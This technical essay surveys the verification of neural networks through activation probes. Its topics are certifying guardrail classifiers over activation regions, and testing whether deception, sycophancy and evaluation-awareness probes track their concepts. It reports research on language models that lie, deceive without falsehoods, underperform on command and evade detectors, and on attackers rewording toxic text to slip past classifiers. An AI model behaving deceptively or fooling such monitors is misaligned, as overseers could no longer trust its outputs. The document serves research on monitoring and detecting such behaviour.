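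Ataei bounded how much a single attention head can contribute to a reading along a probe's direction, and tested the method on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. The bounds were typically four to twenty times tighter than those from standard linear relaxation. They cover variations in the vectors that one head receives, so bounding the whole reading over a set of prompts would also require knowing how far the earlier layers can move those vectors.

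Results that start from the input are mostly limited to the first layers of pretrained language models. Zhang and colleagues tested whether an attention head keeps giving the most weight to the same token when the token embeddings change slightly. They compared two heads in GPT-2 small's first layer that earlier research had put in the same category, using 60 sentences with a repeated name. For changes of up to 0.0005 in each embedding entry, they certified that one head's top token stays the same on every sentence, but could certify this for the other head on only 1.7 per cent of them.

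Of the methods compared, only the paper's own certified more than 40 per cent of cases in the second layer. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, it certified 41.1 per cent and took about 45 minutes per sample. A search for violations suggested that up to 90.9 per cent might be certifiable. The results beyond the first layer use an error term estimated from samples and enlarged by a safety factor, so they are not strict proofs.

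The changes in these experiments are also very small. Zhang and colleagues estimate that changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3 to 7 per cent of the smallest change that would replace one token with another, so the covered sets appear to contain no real prompt other than the original.

If the covered set is a short list of prompts, engineers can run the model on each one. With ten alternatives at each of 20 positions, however, there are 10²⁰ prompts, too many to run. Ataei handles listed substitutions exactly, but only for one attention head at a time.

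No current verifier can prove that a deception probe in the middle of a large language model stays below its threshold on every prompt in a broad class. Engineers can instead prove the bound over a box of activations at the probe's layer and add a run-time monitor, but this proof does not cover the computation that produced the activation.

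## A worked case: certifying a language-model safety classifier

Kezins and colleagues tried this kind of proof on three guardrail classifiers. For each one, they drew a region around the activations of known toxic exchanges between a user and a model, then asked whether the classifier flags every activation in that region by scoring it above its threshold. The score is computed from the activation with only one linear unit and a sigmoid, so a short formula can replace the verifier. The hard part is finding a region that corresponds to toxic text.

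### The classifiers and the exchanges

Kezins and colleagues trained the classifiers themselves, starting from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained them on AEGIS 2.0, a dataset made for this kind of classifier. The linear unit takes as input the activation of one token, in which the network gathers information about the whole text. This is the first token in BERT and the last in the other two.

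The toxic exchanges came from another dataset, *ToxiGen* (2022), which contains GPT-3's continuations of lists of hostile or neutral statements about 13 minority groups. Kezins and colleagues took 10,000 harmful exchanges and 100 benign ones. To see how well a region captures new exchanges, they built it from 9,900 of the harmful ones and tested it on the other 100 and the 100 benign ones. For the proofs, they built the regions from all 10,000 harmful exchanges.

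They also used 100 harmful and 100 benign exchanges to set two thresholds for each classifier. The "optimal" threshold gives the best balance between flagging harmful exchanges and leaving benign ones alone. The "pessimistic" threshold is the lowest score of any harmful exchange in the test, so the classifier misses none of them. But at its pessimistic threshold, the GPT-2 classifier also flags 83 of the 100 benign exchanges.

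### The lowest score in a box

In a box, each entry xᵢ of the activation can take any value between a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ, whatever the other entries are. The sum w·x + b is therefore lowest when every term wᵢxᵢ is as low as it can be. If the weight is positive, that happens at the lower limit, and if it is negative, at the upper limit:

z_min = b + Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ)

Because the sigmoid always increases, the lowest score in the box is the sigmoid of z_min.

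Suppose the weights are (2, −1), there is no constant term, and the box has x₁ between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 0.8. The first term is lowest at x₁ = 0.5, where it is 1, and the second is lowest at x₂ = 0.8, where it is −0.8. So z_min is 0.2 and the lowest score is about 0.55. With a threshold of 0.5, this proves that the classifier flags everything in the box. With a threshold of 0.6, the claim is false, and the corner (0.5, 0.8) is a counterexample.

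The calculation takes one step per entry and is exact, so it never returns "unknown". But if the activations lie along a diagonal, an ordinary box around them has empty corners, like the box in the steering example, and the lowest score may be at one of those corners. Kezins and colleagues therefore use singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, to find the directions in which the activations vary most, and rotate the box to follow them. They rotate the weights in the same way, which leaves every score unchanged, and then apply the same formula.

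### Every configuration failed

Kezins and colleagues first drew one rotated box around all the harmful activations. They then used a clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN to find dense groups and drew a box around each. Every configuration contained a counterexample for all three classifiers at both thresholds. They don't say how many boxes the clustered configurations had or how many of them failed.

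| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal threshold | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Pessimistic threshold | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Test exchanges flagged, of 100 harmful (optimal threshold) | 86 | 85 | 100 |
| Lowest score among the 10,000 harmful exchanges | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

They conclude that all three classifiers have "safety holes" and that good test results are not the same as formal safety. The classifiers also give very low scores to some of the harmful exchanges used to build the boxes, as the last row of the table shows. In one example they print, the user's message is a list of sexist claims and the response is a remark about local news articles. These low scores are their reply to the objection that the counterexamples may lie in parts of the boxes where no real exchange produces an activation.

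The reply shows that the classifiers make real mistakes, but it also means the single boxes don't need the proof. A box around all 10,000 activations contains the one with the lowest score, so the lowest score in GPT-2's box cannot be above 0.002. Running the classifier on the 10,000 exchanges is therefore enough to show that the box fails. The ordinary test had already made this likely for BERT and GPT-2, which missed 14 and 15 of the 100 harmful test exchanges at their optimal thresholds.

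The reply is incomplete for the clustered boxes. HDBSCAN can leave scattered points out of every cluster, so the lowest-scoring exchanges may not be in any box. Kezins and colleagues do not report whether the boxes include them.

Boxes of this size would probably fail even around exchanges that the classifier handles perfectly. The worst corner combines the least favourable value of every entry, which no real activation is likely to do. Suppose the activation has 768 entries, as in GPT-2 small, and that they are uncorrelated and affect the score equally. If each ranges four standard deviations either side of its average, the worst corner lowers the sum of their effects by 768 × 4 = 3,072 units, where one unit is the standard deviation of a single entry's effect. The standard deviation of the sum is √768, or about 28 units, so the corner is about 111 standard deviations below the average exchange.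 Entries with unequal effects would give a smaller figure, but a box with hundreds of dimensions can still contain many unrealistic counterexamples.

Kezins and colleagues took the rotated boxes from *ANTONIO*, an earlier tool for verifying text classifiers that one of them helped develop (Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2023). Casadio and colleagues had already found that proofs fail on boxes drawn naively around the data. They responded by changing the boxes, for example by shrinking them to exclude sentences of the other class or drawing them around a single sentence and its variants, and by retraining the classifier on the worst points in each box. Kezins and colleagues treat such failures as evidence against the classifier, so they need stronger evidence that the counterexamples resemble real text.

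The labels need checking too. When GPT-3 was given toxic prompts, annotators judged only 67.7 per cent of the texts it wrote to be toxic. The figure was 40.3 per cent for the *ToxiGen* texts generated specifically to fool a toxicity classifier. This matters less if the classifier also reads the hostile prompt, as it appears to in the printed examples. Still, someone would have to read the lowest-scoring exchanges to know how many are real misses.

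The results also provide little evidence about the guardrails that companies deploy. Kezins and colleagues trained each classifier for only one or two passes through its training data, and the whole study took about four hours of GPU time.

### How much the boxes captured

A single box captured 83 per cent of the held-out harmful activations for GPT-2 but only 23 per cent for Llama. Clustering raised Llama's figure to 28 per cent at best and lowered GPT-2's to about 61 per cent. Kezins and colleagues infer that the larger model's representations of harm are spread so widely that no simple shape encloses them well. They also list the number of dimensions as a limitation of boxes, and this alone could explain much of the difference.

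A new exchange falls outside the box if even one entry of its activation is higher or lower than in all 9,900 exchanges used to build the box. For any given entry, the chance of this is about 2 in 9,901. Llama's activation has 4,096 entries, so if they varied independently, only about 44 per cent of new exchanges would fall inside, however the model represented harm. For GPT-2's 768 entries, the same calculation gives 86 per cent, close to the observed 83. Llama's observed 23 per cent is lower than the calculated 44, possibly because the box's axes were fitted to the same exchanges as its limits. This makes the box too tight for new exchanges, especially when there are few exchanges per dimension.

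GPT-2's box has the opposite problem of capturing too many benign exchanges. Kezins and colleagues report a precision of 56 per cent, which they describe as the share of benign activations that the box excludes. That would mean the box contained 44 of the 100 benign test exchanges. Precision usually means the share of captured activations that are harmful, and by that definition the box would have contained about 65. Either way, a classifier that met the specification on this box would have to flag a large share of benign exchanges.

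### Turning a counterexample back into text

Kezins and colleagues cannot show what text a counterexample represents. They call recovering that text "fundamentally impossible" because a counterexample is a single vector that compresses the whole exchange.

This is too strong for activations that real text produces. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in models that read from left to right, such as GPT-2 and Llama, different prompts almost certainly give different activations at the last token, so that activation identifies the prompt in principle. But the paper's recovery method needs the activations at every token, and the paper leaves an efficient method for the last token alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) also used the activations at every token, and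 exactly recovered the text of 97.5 per cent of a set of ten-token prompts from GPT-2's last layer.

The corner of a box, by contrast, almost certainly belongs to no prompt, because there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length and a box contains infinitely many points. If so, even a perfect recovery method could not recover a prompt from it. A real prompt might produce an activation close to the corner and also get a low score, but the proof gives no evidence that one does. Kezins and colleagues still advise treating such results as sensitive, since an attacker with access to the model's weights might learn something from them.

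### Gaussian mixtures

The other kind of region is a Gaussian mixture, which has no hard edges. It describes the harmful activations as random draws from a few overlapping bell-shaped clouds. Each cloud has a share of the total, an average activation μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which gives how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together.

A linear function of a Gaussian vector is Gaussian, so within one cloud the sum w·x + b has mean w·μ + b and variance wᵀΣw. The score exceeds the threshold τ when this sum exceeds ln(τ/(1 − τ)). The Gaussian cumulative distribution function then gives the probability that a random draw from the cloud scores above the threshold. The certificate is the average of these probabilities over the clouds, weighted by their shares.

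In the earlier example, suppose the harmful activations form one cloud centred in the middle of the box, at (0.75, 0.4), with uncorrelated entries and standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2. With weights (2, −1), the sum has an average of 1.1 and a variance of 4 × 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.08, so its standard deviation is about 0.28. A threshold of 0.6 on the score corresponds to about 0.41 on the sum, which is 2.5 standard deviations below the average, so about 99.3 per cent of draws are above the threshold. The box failed at the same threshold because of a corner to which the mixture assigns little probability.

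| Share of the fitted mixture that the classifier flags | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal threshold | 55% | 90% | 80% |
| Pessimistic threshold | 100% | 98% | 80% |

These percentages are exact for the fitted mixture, but they apply to harmful exchanges only if the mixture describes those exchanges well. The ordinary test suggests that it does not for two of the classifiers. At its optimal threshold, BERT flagged 86 of the 100 harmful test exchanges, compared with 55 per cent under the mixture. Llama flagged all 100, compared with 80 per cent under the mixture. If a fifth of harmful exchanges scored below Llama's threshold of 0.80, at least one of 100 typical ones would almost certainly do so. Only GPT-2's figures are close, at 85 and 90 per cent.

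BERT's mixture is a single cloud, so it models the sum as a symmetric bell curve. A figure of 55 per cent means that the average of the sum is only about 0.13 standard deviations above the threshold, with almost half of the curve below it. But if most exchanges score slightly above the threshold and a few score far below, the average can be in the same place while the classifier flags far more than half. Kezins and colleagues interpret the drop from 100 to 55 per cent as a weakness in BERT's safety margin, but it may partly result from fitting a symmetric curve to lopsided data.

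Kezins and colleagues acknowledge a further problem with Llama's mixture. They treated the entries within each cloud as uncorrelated, because estimating how thousands of entries vary together takes far more than 10,000 activations. In the example, a correlation of −0.9 between the two entries would raise the variance of the sum from 0.08 to 0.152 and lower the share above the threshold from 99.3 to about 96 per cent. A positive correlation would raise the share. Ignoring correlations can therefore make a certificate too generous or too strict.

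Kezins and colleagues tested the mixtures on held-out exchanges by checking how many fell in the region of high probability. This region contains about 95 per cent of the fitted distribution by design, and with Llama's simplified mixture it contained up to 97 per cent of new harmful activations. But a mixture can pass this test and still be wrong about how many activations fall below the classifier's threshold. A more direct check would be to compare the share of the 10,000 exchanges that the classifier flags with the mixture's figure. They had already run the classifiers on these exchanges but report only the lowest scores.

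### What a positive certificate would have meant

If a box had passed, the classifier would have been guaranteed to flag every exchange whose last-layer activation lies in the box, including exchanges nobody had tested. Rounding errors aside, this guarantee needs no further assumption. It would not have covered harmful exchanges outside the box, which for Llama included 77 of the 100 held-out ones. Kezins and colleagues note that types of harm missing from the data, such as help with self-harm or chemical weapons, get no certificate.

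The transformer below the linear unit determines which exchanges produce activations in the box, and the proof does not cover the transformer. An attacker who rewords a toxic message changes its activation, perhaps enough to move it out of the box. A run-time monitor could detect this, but it would add little here, because once the network has computed the activation, one more sum gives the classifier's score, which directly determines whether the message is flagged.

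For typical harmful exchanges, then, a certificate on Llama's box would have been less informative than the ordinary test, in which the classifier flagged all 100. The certificate would have been more informative about attacks that change the activation but keep it in the box, because a proof covers every such change and a test covers only those someone tried. How useful this is depends on how many real texts have activations in the box. Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues point out that a proof over a region without any unseen sentences gives no more assurance than measuring accuracy.

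A box can also contain the embeddings of sentences that belong to another class. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, give an example from a classifier that detects when users ask whether they are talking to a human. They asked a language model to rephrase one such question, and it produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is a different question. If the embedding of that sentence lies in a certified region, the proof guarantees that the classifier mislabels it.

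They also found a trade-off between how easy a region is to certify and how many unseen sentences it contains. Regions drawn around a sentence and its paraphrases were easier to certify and contained more unseen sentences than equal-sided boxes drawn around single sentences. The sentence classifiers in the 2026 verification competition use regions of this kind, and Ladner and colleagues say these classifiers deal with questions about whether a chatbot is a robot and requests for medical advice. A certificate for such a region covers only rewordings of one message, which is much narrower than toxic text in general, but people can read the paraphrases and check that they belong together.

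## Testing whether the reading tracks the concept

People have to test a probe on examples where they already know whether the concept is present, because they can't tell what it detects by reading its weights, the way they can read a set of paraphrases. How well the probe has to do depends on which errors would undermine the specification.

### Which errors matter

| Form of specification | Error that undermines it | Example | Effect of the opposite error |
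|---|---|---|---|
| Condition: if the road bends right, the car does not steer far left | Miss | The probe misses a right-hand bend in heavy rain. The proof does not cover that image, and the car may steer left. | The probe mistakes a straight road for a bend, so the verifier has to prove the property there too. |
| Bound: the deception score stays below its threshold | Miss | The model lies in a way the probe does not detect. The score stays low and the specification holds. | An honest answer raises the score, so the proof fails. |
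| Required reason: the output is "truck" only if the reading for wheels is high | False alarm | Tarmac raises the reading, so the network can call an empty road a truck and still comply. | The reading stays low on a truck with visible wheels, so the proof fails. |

If the specification compares two readings, as in wheels > ears, a miss on ears can make it hold when it shouldn't, just as a false alarm on wheels can.

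Engineers can reduce misses by lowering the threshold in a condition or a bound. This makes the proof harder, because the verifier has to cover more activations for a condition and prove a stricter limit for a bound.

For the first two forms, the useful figure is the miss rate at the exact threshold in the specification, because overall accuracy can hide misses. If 10 of 1,000 test answers are deceptive, a probe that never raises an alarm misses all 10 but is still 99 per cent accurate.

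### Accuracy on held-out examples

The basic test is to run the probe on labelled examples outside its training set. This shows whether the probe works on data like its training data, with a precision that depends on the number of examples. If a probe detects all 10 deceptive answers in a test, its true miss rate could still be substantial, since a probe that misses 26 per cent of deceptive answers would get the same result about one time in 20. With 300 deceptive answers and no misses, the corresponding miss rate is about 1 per cent.

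Rare behaviours provide few examples for training a probe. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes on 1 to 10 examples of spam or dishonest answers, together with either equally few ordinary examples or many more (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). They measured the results with AUROC, the probability that a random example of the concept scores higher than a random example without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the five best types of probe, the extra ordinary examples raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. With the threshold set so that 1 per cent of ordinary examples caused a false alarm, the probes trained with the extra examples also caught 9.3 percentage points more of the spam and 3.4 points more of the dishonest answers.

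When ordinary examples are plentiful, a few examples of a behaviour become more useful for training but not for testing. Tyagi and Heimersheim used balanced test sets, with as many examples of the concept as ordinary ones. If only ten cases of a model's misbehaviour exist, engineers who train on all ten have none left to estimate the miss rate. Tyagi and Heimersheim also removed test cases where the model did not know the right answer, and they caution that spam is a fairly simple concept for a modern model.

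AUROC is also limited as evidence for a specification because it ignores the threshold. Suppose honest answers score between 0 and 1, deceptive ones score between 2 and 3, and the threshold is 1.5. If every score falls by 2 on a new dataset, AUROC is still 1, but the probe misses every deceptive answer.

### Control tasks with random labels

A probe with enough capacity can learn to predict a concept from its training labels, even if the network does not directly represent that concept. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, test for this with meaningless labels. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only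 by memorising which word has which tag. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes do equally well on the real task. But the neural network probe learns random tags almost as well as real ones, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. The same concern applies to the small neural network that Cheng and colleagues used to detect right-hand bends. Linear readings are easier to verify, and the random-tag result is another reason to prefer them.

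Selectivity, however, depends on how easily a probe can recognise individual words in the activations, as well as on the probe's capacity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike natural language, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control-task accuracy dropped substantially when the activations came from a randomly initialised model.

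Researchers can adapt the control to whatever shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict success or failure from activations at different positions in a model's reasoning. Some positions have higher success rates than others, so a probe could do well by recognising the position alone. The paper therefore shuffles the labels only among activations at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks any other link between activations and labels. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

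Beating a control shows that the activations contain information related to the labels, but not what that information is. If every deceptive answer in a dataset is longer than every honest one, a probe that detects only length will easily beat a control with shuffled labels.

### New datasets and negated statements

A probe that relies on a coincidence in its training data should do worse on data without that coincidence. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested this on truth probes for LLaMA 30B in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They trained the probes on true and false statements about several topics, such as cities and animals, and tested them on another topic. On scientific facts, the probes were right 81 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the layer. On negated versions of these statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy was 37 to 41 per cent.

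Guessing would be right on about 50 per cent of the negations. A probe that ignored the word "not" would give each statement and its negation the same answer, so it would be right on about 18 per cent. The results lie between these two figures, which suggests that the probes responded partly to a sentence's subject matter rather than its truth. When Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

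Later probes did much better. *Truth is universal* introduces a classifier to address this failure. It separates simple true and false statements with 94 per cent accuracy and detects more complex lies with 95 per cent accuracy. The negation failure therefore came from particular probes and training sets, and does not show that language models lack a usable representation of truth. It does show that a probe can be accurate on several topics and still fail when a single word negates a statement.

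*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) tested transfer for three behaviours on Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the AUROC of the best of its five probes on each dataset.

| Behaviour | Held-out data like the training data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1.000 | 0.992 on AI Liar, 0.706 on Roleplaying |
| High-stakes situations | 0.996 | 0.774 |
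| Sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) | 0.976 | 0.879 |

The two results for deception differ because the datasets define it differently. In the training data, the system prompt tells the model to be honest or deceptive, and the same answer follows either way. AI Liar likewise uses a background story to make an identical answer honest or deceptive. In Roleplaying, the story is the same and the answers differ. The probes read only the answer's activations, but these also carry information from the prompt. A probe could therefore do well on AI Liar by detecting a prompt that calls for deception, which would not help it on Roleplaying.

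Model size may also matter. An earlier probe of a similar design, trained on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, reached 0.964 on Roleplaying. Bajwa and Poesio think size is the most plausible explanation for the gap, but they did not test a larger model. In their results, probes transferred well when the new data resembled the training data, and their performance dropped most when it did not. A probe's error rates, like coverage, therefore have to be measured under the conditions of use.

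### Separating the concept from its companions

New data may contain the same coincidences as the old. A more direct test is to choose a concept that usually accompanies the target and build examples that contain one without the other.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, did this for eight linear probes from earlier work on truth, lies and deception. In one set of examples, a model has to answer a simple sum and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer appears in round brackets and the false one in square brackets, so the false answer is the one that follows the instruction. In another set, earlier examples reward wrong answers, which makes a false statement more likely than a true one as the model's next output. In a third, the model plays a character who privately holds a false belief. Every one of the eight probes failed on at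 least one set. Many had learned to detect whether an answer was likely or followed instructions, because true answers usually have both properties in the training data.

The researchers also trained a new probe that passed all three tests. Its training data included true answers that conflict with an instruction, so it had trained on cases somewhat like the test with brackets. Still, the result shows that better training data can remove known confusions. But the method can test only for confusions that someone has thought of.

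Another approach is to prevent such confusions when writing the data. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) define each concept in writing, then have a language model generate pairs of sentences that share a template, with the concept present in only one. For ambition, one character aims to reach a million followers and another needs the followers to see something. A language model labels the sentences, and the researchers refine its instructions until its labels match people's on more than 90 per cent of at least 360 examples. Up to a tenth of the labels could therefore be wrong before the researchers filter the pairs, so a miss rate measured against such labels can't be trusted to within one per cent.

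Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, examined how much concepts overlap in three language models doing two-digit addition and multiplication. They chose arithmetic because every intermediate quantity is known. They split a successful probe result into four claims:

- the concept can be decoded from the activations
- the activations form a particular shape, such as a helix
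- the shape belongs to this concept and not to a related one
- the model's output depends on it

The tests of these claims covered many combinations of model, task, layer, concept and way of preparing the activations. When the activations were left unprepared, the concept could be decoded in 89 per cent of 1,620 combinations. But depending on the model and task, 78 to 91 per cent of concept pairs had directions that overlapped more than chance would explain.

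In 23 × 17 = 391, for example, the final 1 follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for the last digit of the answer might be reading the product 21. To test for this, Kumar and colleagues removed the directions of related concepts and checked whether the evidence for the shape became stronger. It did in only 19 per cent of the 1,330 combinations they could test, and only 46 of these satisfied all four claims.

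That count is a stricter standard than a specification needs, because a specification doesn't require the activations to form a helix. Overlap with a related concept undermines the concept link only when the relation between the two concepts can fail to hold in use. A product such as 21 always determines its last digit, so a probe for the last digit can read the product without going wrong. Wheels and trucks usually occur together but don't have to, so a probe for one that reads the other can go wrong.

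### Changing the activation

Unlike in the tests so far, in an intervention researchers change the network's activation along the probe's direction and observe the effect on the output. They can remove the component in that direction, replace it with the component from another input, or add to it (called steering). If the output changes as expected, and by more than it does for random directions, the network probably uses information in that direction.

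When Kumar and colleagues removed all the directions that each probe used, the models' accuracy at arithmetic fell by an average of 12.6 percentage points. They also removed only the directions that the shape occupied and compared the effect with that of removing random directions. The difference reached their threshold in 41 per cent of the combinations where the shape belonged to the concept and 42 per cent of those where it did not. So an intervention can show that a direction affects the network's behaviour without showing that the direction is labelled with the right concept.

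In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to detect whether a model is in a test or in real use. Its AUROC was 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions and 0.584 for a classifier that used only the length of the prompt. They also told the model to do badly on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6 to 15.6 per cent. Steering along probe directions recovered less than 5 per cent of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence to the prompt recovered 83 per cent.

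They also steered with sparse autoencoder features. The best of these recovered 25 per cent, which corresponds to an accuracy of only about 26 per cent. Steering may have confused the model into guessing, which would score 25 per cent because the questions have four options. A feature for Japanese emoticons recovered almost as much, 21.8 per cent, which supports this explanation. Tests like this need unrelated features as controls for the same reason that probes need random labels.

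A probe may still be useful even if changing its reading doesn't change the network's output. For a condition or a bound, the reading only has to be high when the concept is present, just as a thermometer detects a fever without causing it. But if a specification requires the concept to be a reason for the answer, the head must also use the reading. If the head doesn't use the reading for wheels, then wheels are not the reason for the answer "truck", however accurately the reading detects them.

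Researchers must also run the intervention with the same direction that appears in the specification. Bajwa and Poesio computed one direction for deception by logistic regression and another by subtracting the average honest activation from the average deceptive one. Logistic regression gave the best detector across the two new datasets combined. But on data like the training data, steering with the difference of averages changed the model's judgement of whether a dialogue was deceptive by up to 1.53 times the gap between honest and deceptive dialogues, while steering at the same strength with the logistic-regression direction changed it by only 0.13 times the gap. On the new datasets, neither direction had much effect on how deceptive the model's own answers were, as rated by an AI judge that they did not check against people. A successful intervention with one direction is therefore weak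 evidence for a proof about another, even if both are labelled "deception".

### Why average accuracy is weak support for a proof

A test measures how often a probe is wrong on inputs like those in the test set, but a verifier searches the whole covered set, which includes activations unlike any that the test inputs produce.

Suppose a concept is present whenever a₁ + a₂ is at least 1, and that a₁ and a₂ are equal in every test example. A probe that reads only a₁, with a threshold of 0.5, makes no mistakes on this data. Let the covered set consist of every activation with a₁ between 0 and 0.45 and a₂ between 0 and 1. The verifier can prove that the reading stays below 0.5 on this set. But the set includes (0.4, 0.9), where the sum is 1.3. If an input produces that activation, the probe wrongly reports that the concept is absent, even though it made no test errors and the proof is correct.

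More test examples of the same kind would not reveal the problem, because they would all have equal entries. Engineers need labelled inputs whose activations lie in the less familiar parts of the covered set. If no such inputs exist, nobody can tell whether the probe is right in those parts, and the only remedy is to tighten the covered set.

Rare probe errors can also dominate the counterexamples when a proof fails. For example, a test set might contain images of 10,000 left-hand bends and 10,000 right-hand bends. The network steers far left on all the left-hand bends, as it should, and on one right-hand bend by mistake. The probe correctly classifies every right-hand bend but misclassifies 10 of the left-hand bends (0.1 per cent) as right-hand. A search for cases where the probe detects a right-hand bend and the network steers far left finds 11, of which 10 are probe errors. A verifier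 has even more opportunity to find such errors because it is not limited to real images.

### Who decides what counts as deception

Every test in this section needs labels. Two people looking at a photograph will usually agree on whether the road bends, but to label a model's output as deceptive, they also need to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do, and neither is visible in the text.

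Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers do not yet have the examples they would need to evaluate a deception detector. They are mainly concerned with strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. A poker player who bluffs does this, but a stick insect misleads predators without trying to, and it is often unclear which of the two a language model resembles. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned only a reflex, with no aim of making Alice believe anything.

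Smith and colleagues describe two further ambiguities. Many datasets ask a model to play a deceptive character, and the model may be following the instruction without intending to mislead. A prompt can also appear to change what the model believes, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers may be honest.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) avoids the question of intent by labelling falsehoods instead. It counts a response as a knowing falsehood if it asserts at least one statement that the model believes to be false. It establishes what the model believes from evidence in the conversation or by asking the model in a neutral setting. The paper reports that detecting falsehoods still catches many of the most noticeable kinds of misbehaviour, including sabotage.

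This definition leaves out misleading statements that are true. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tested three open models and found that some could reliably deceive without saying anything false. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, notes that a lie detector scores only assertions, so a model can conceal a great deal without being detected. Proving that a falsehood probe's reading stays low would not rule out either behaviour, even if the probe were perfect.

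Testers must also choose what "believes" means. When a model plays a conspiracy theorist and says that the Moon landing took place on a film set, von Klinski and colleagues label this a lie, because the same model says otherwise as an ordinary assistant. They chose this definition for safety reasons, since the user sees the same false claim whatever the model's reason for making it. Someone who judged the model by its character's beliefs would label the statement honest. The same probe could look excellent or useless depending on the definition, and collecting more labels would not settle which definition to use.

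Researchers can also train a model to hold one belief and state another, so that they know the right label in advance. *Did you lie?* (2026) found that existing models of this kind often don't hold the intended belief, which makes earlier results, good or bad, hard to interpret. It introduced 13 new models and verified their beliefs using the reasoning they write before answering.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested four lie detectors, two of which were activation probes. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detected prompted lies better in more capable models. Both probes performed much worse on the 13 specially trained models. Only the detector that used another language model to read the written reasoning still performed well, with an average accuracy of 82 per cent across lies and honest answers, partly because the researchers had selected models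 whose beliefs were readable in that reasoning. They conclude that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

A specification should name what the labels mark. If researchers label an answer deceptive when it contradicts the model's reply to a neutral question, then a low score is evidence about that kind of contradiction, and calling it a proof about deception would claim more than anyone has tested.

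## Whether a bounded probe score shows that a concept is absent

Suppose a verifier has proved that a deception probe's score stays below its threshold t on every covered input. To conclude that the model is never deceptive on those inputs, someone needs this argument:

1. The score is below t for every covered input.
2. Whenever the concept is present on a covered input, the score is at least t.
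3. So the concept is absent on every covered input.

The argument is valid, but the verifier proves only the first premise. The second premise, which is half of the concept link, is that the probe has no misses anywhere in the covered set. The proof can't support this premise because the verifier's calculation doesn't use labels. If researchers relabelled half of the honest answers as deceptive after training the probe, every step of the proof would still be correct.

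The two premises conflict if the covered set includes a known case of the concept, such as an input on which the model is known to be deceptive. A proof of the first premise then shows that the probe misses that input, so the second premise is false and the proof is evidence against the probe.

### A concept that no straight line separates

Take an activation with two entries and four equally likely values. The concept is absent at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and present at (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

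Logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe, computes z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + b and turns it into a score with a sigmoid. Training finds the weights and b that minimise the average penalty over all activations. The penalty for each activation is ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ) if the concept is present and ln(1 + eᶻ) if it is absent. Both penalties are convex, so the average penalty at two values of z is never lower than the penalty at their average. The two "present" activations average to (0, 0), and so do the two "absent" ones, so z averages to b in both classes whatever the weights are. Non-zero weights can therefore only increase the average penalty, and b = 0 is best because the classes are equally common. The trained probe has zero weights and gives every activation a score of 0.5.

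As with the all-zero probe in the first section, a verifier can immediately prove a bound, such as a score of at most 0.6 for all activations. But the activation still encodes the concept, because the product a₁a₂ is −1 whenever the concept is present and 1 whenever it is absent. Later layers can use this information. For example, the tiny network from the first section, applied to this activation, computes ReLU(a₁ − a₂) + ReLU(a₂ − a₁), which is 2 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent.

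Testing this probe on labelled examples would reveal that it does no better than chance. But people may take the failure to train a good probe as evidence that the network does not represent the concept, which would be wrong here. A probe can also fail in this way on only one kind of deception, and its average accuracy may hide that failure.

### A probe that reads one of two directions

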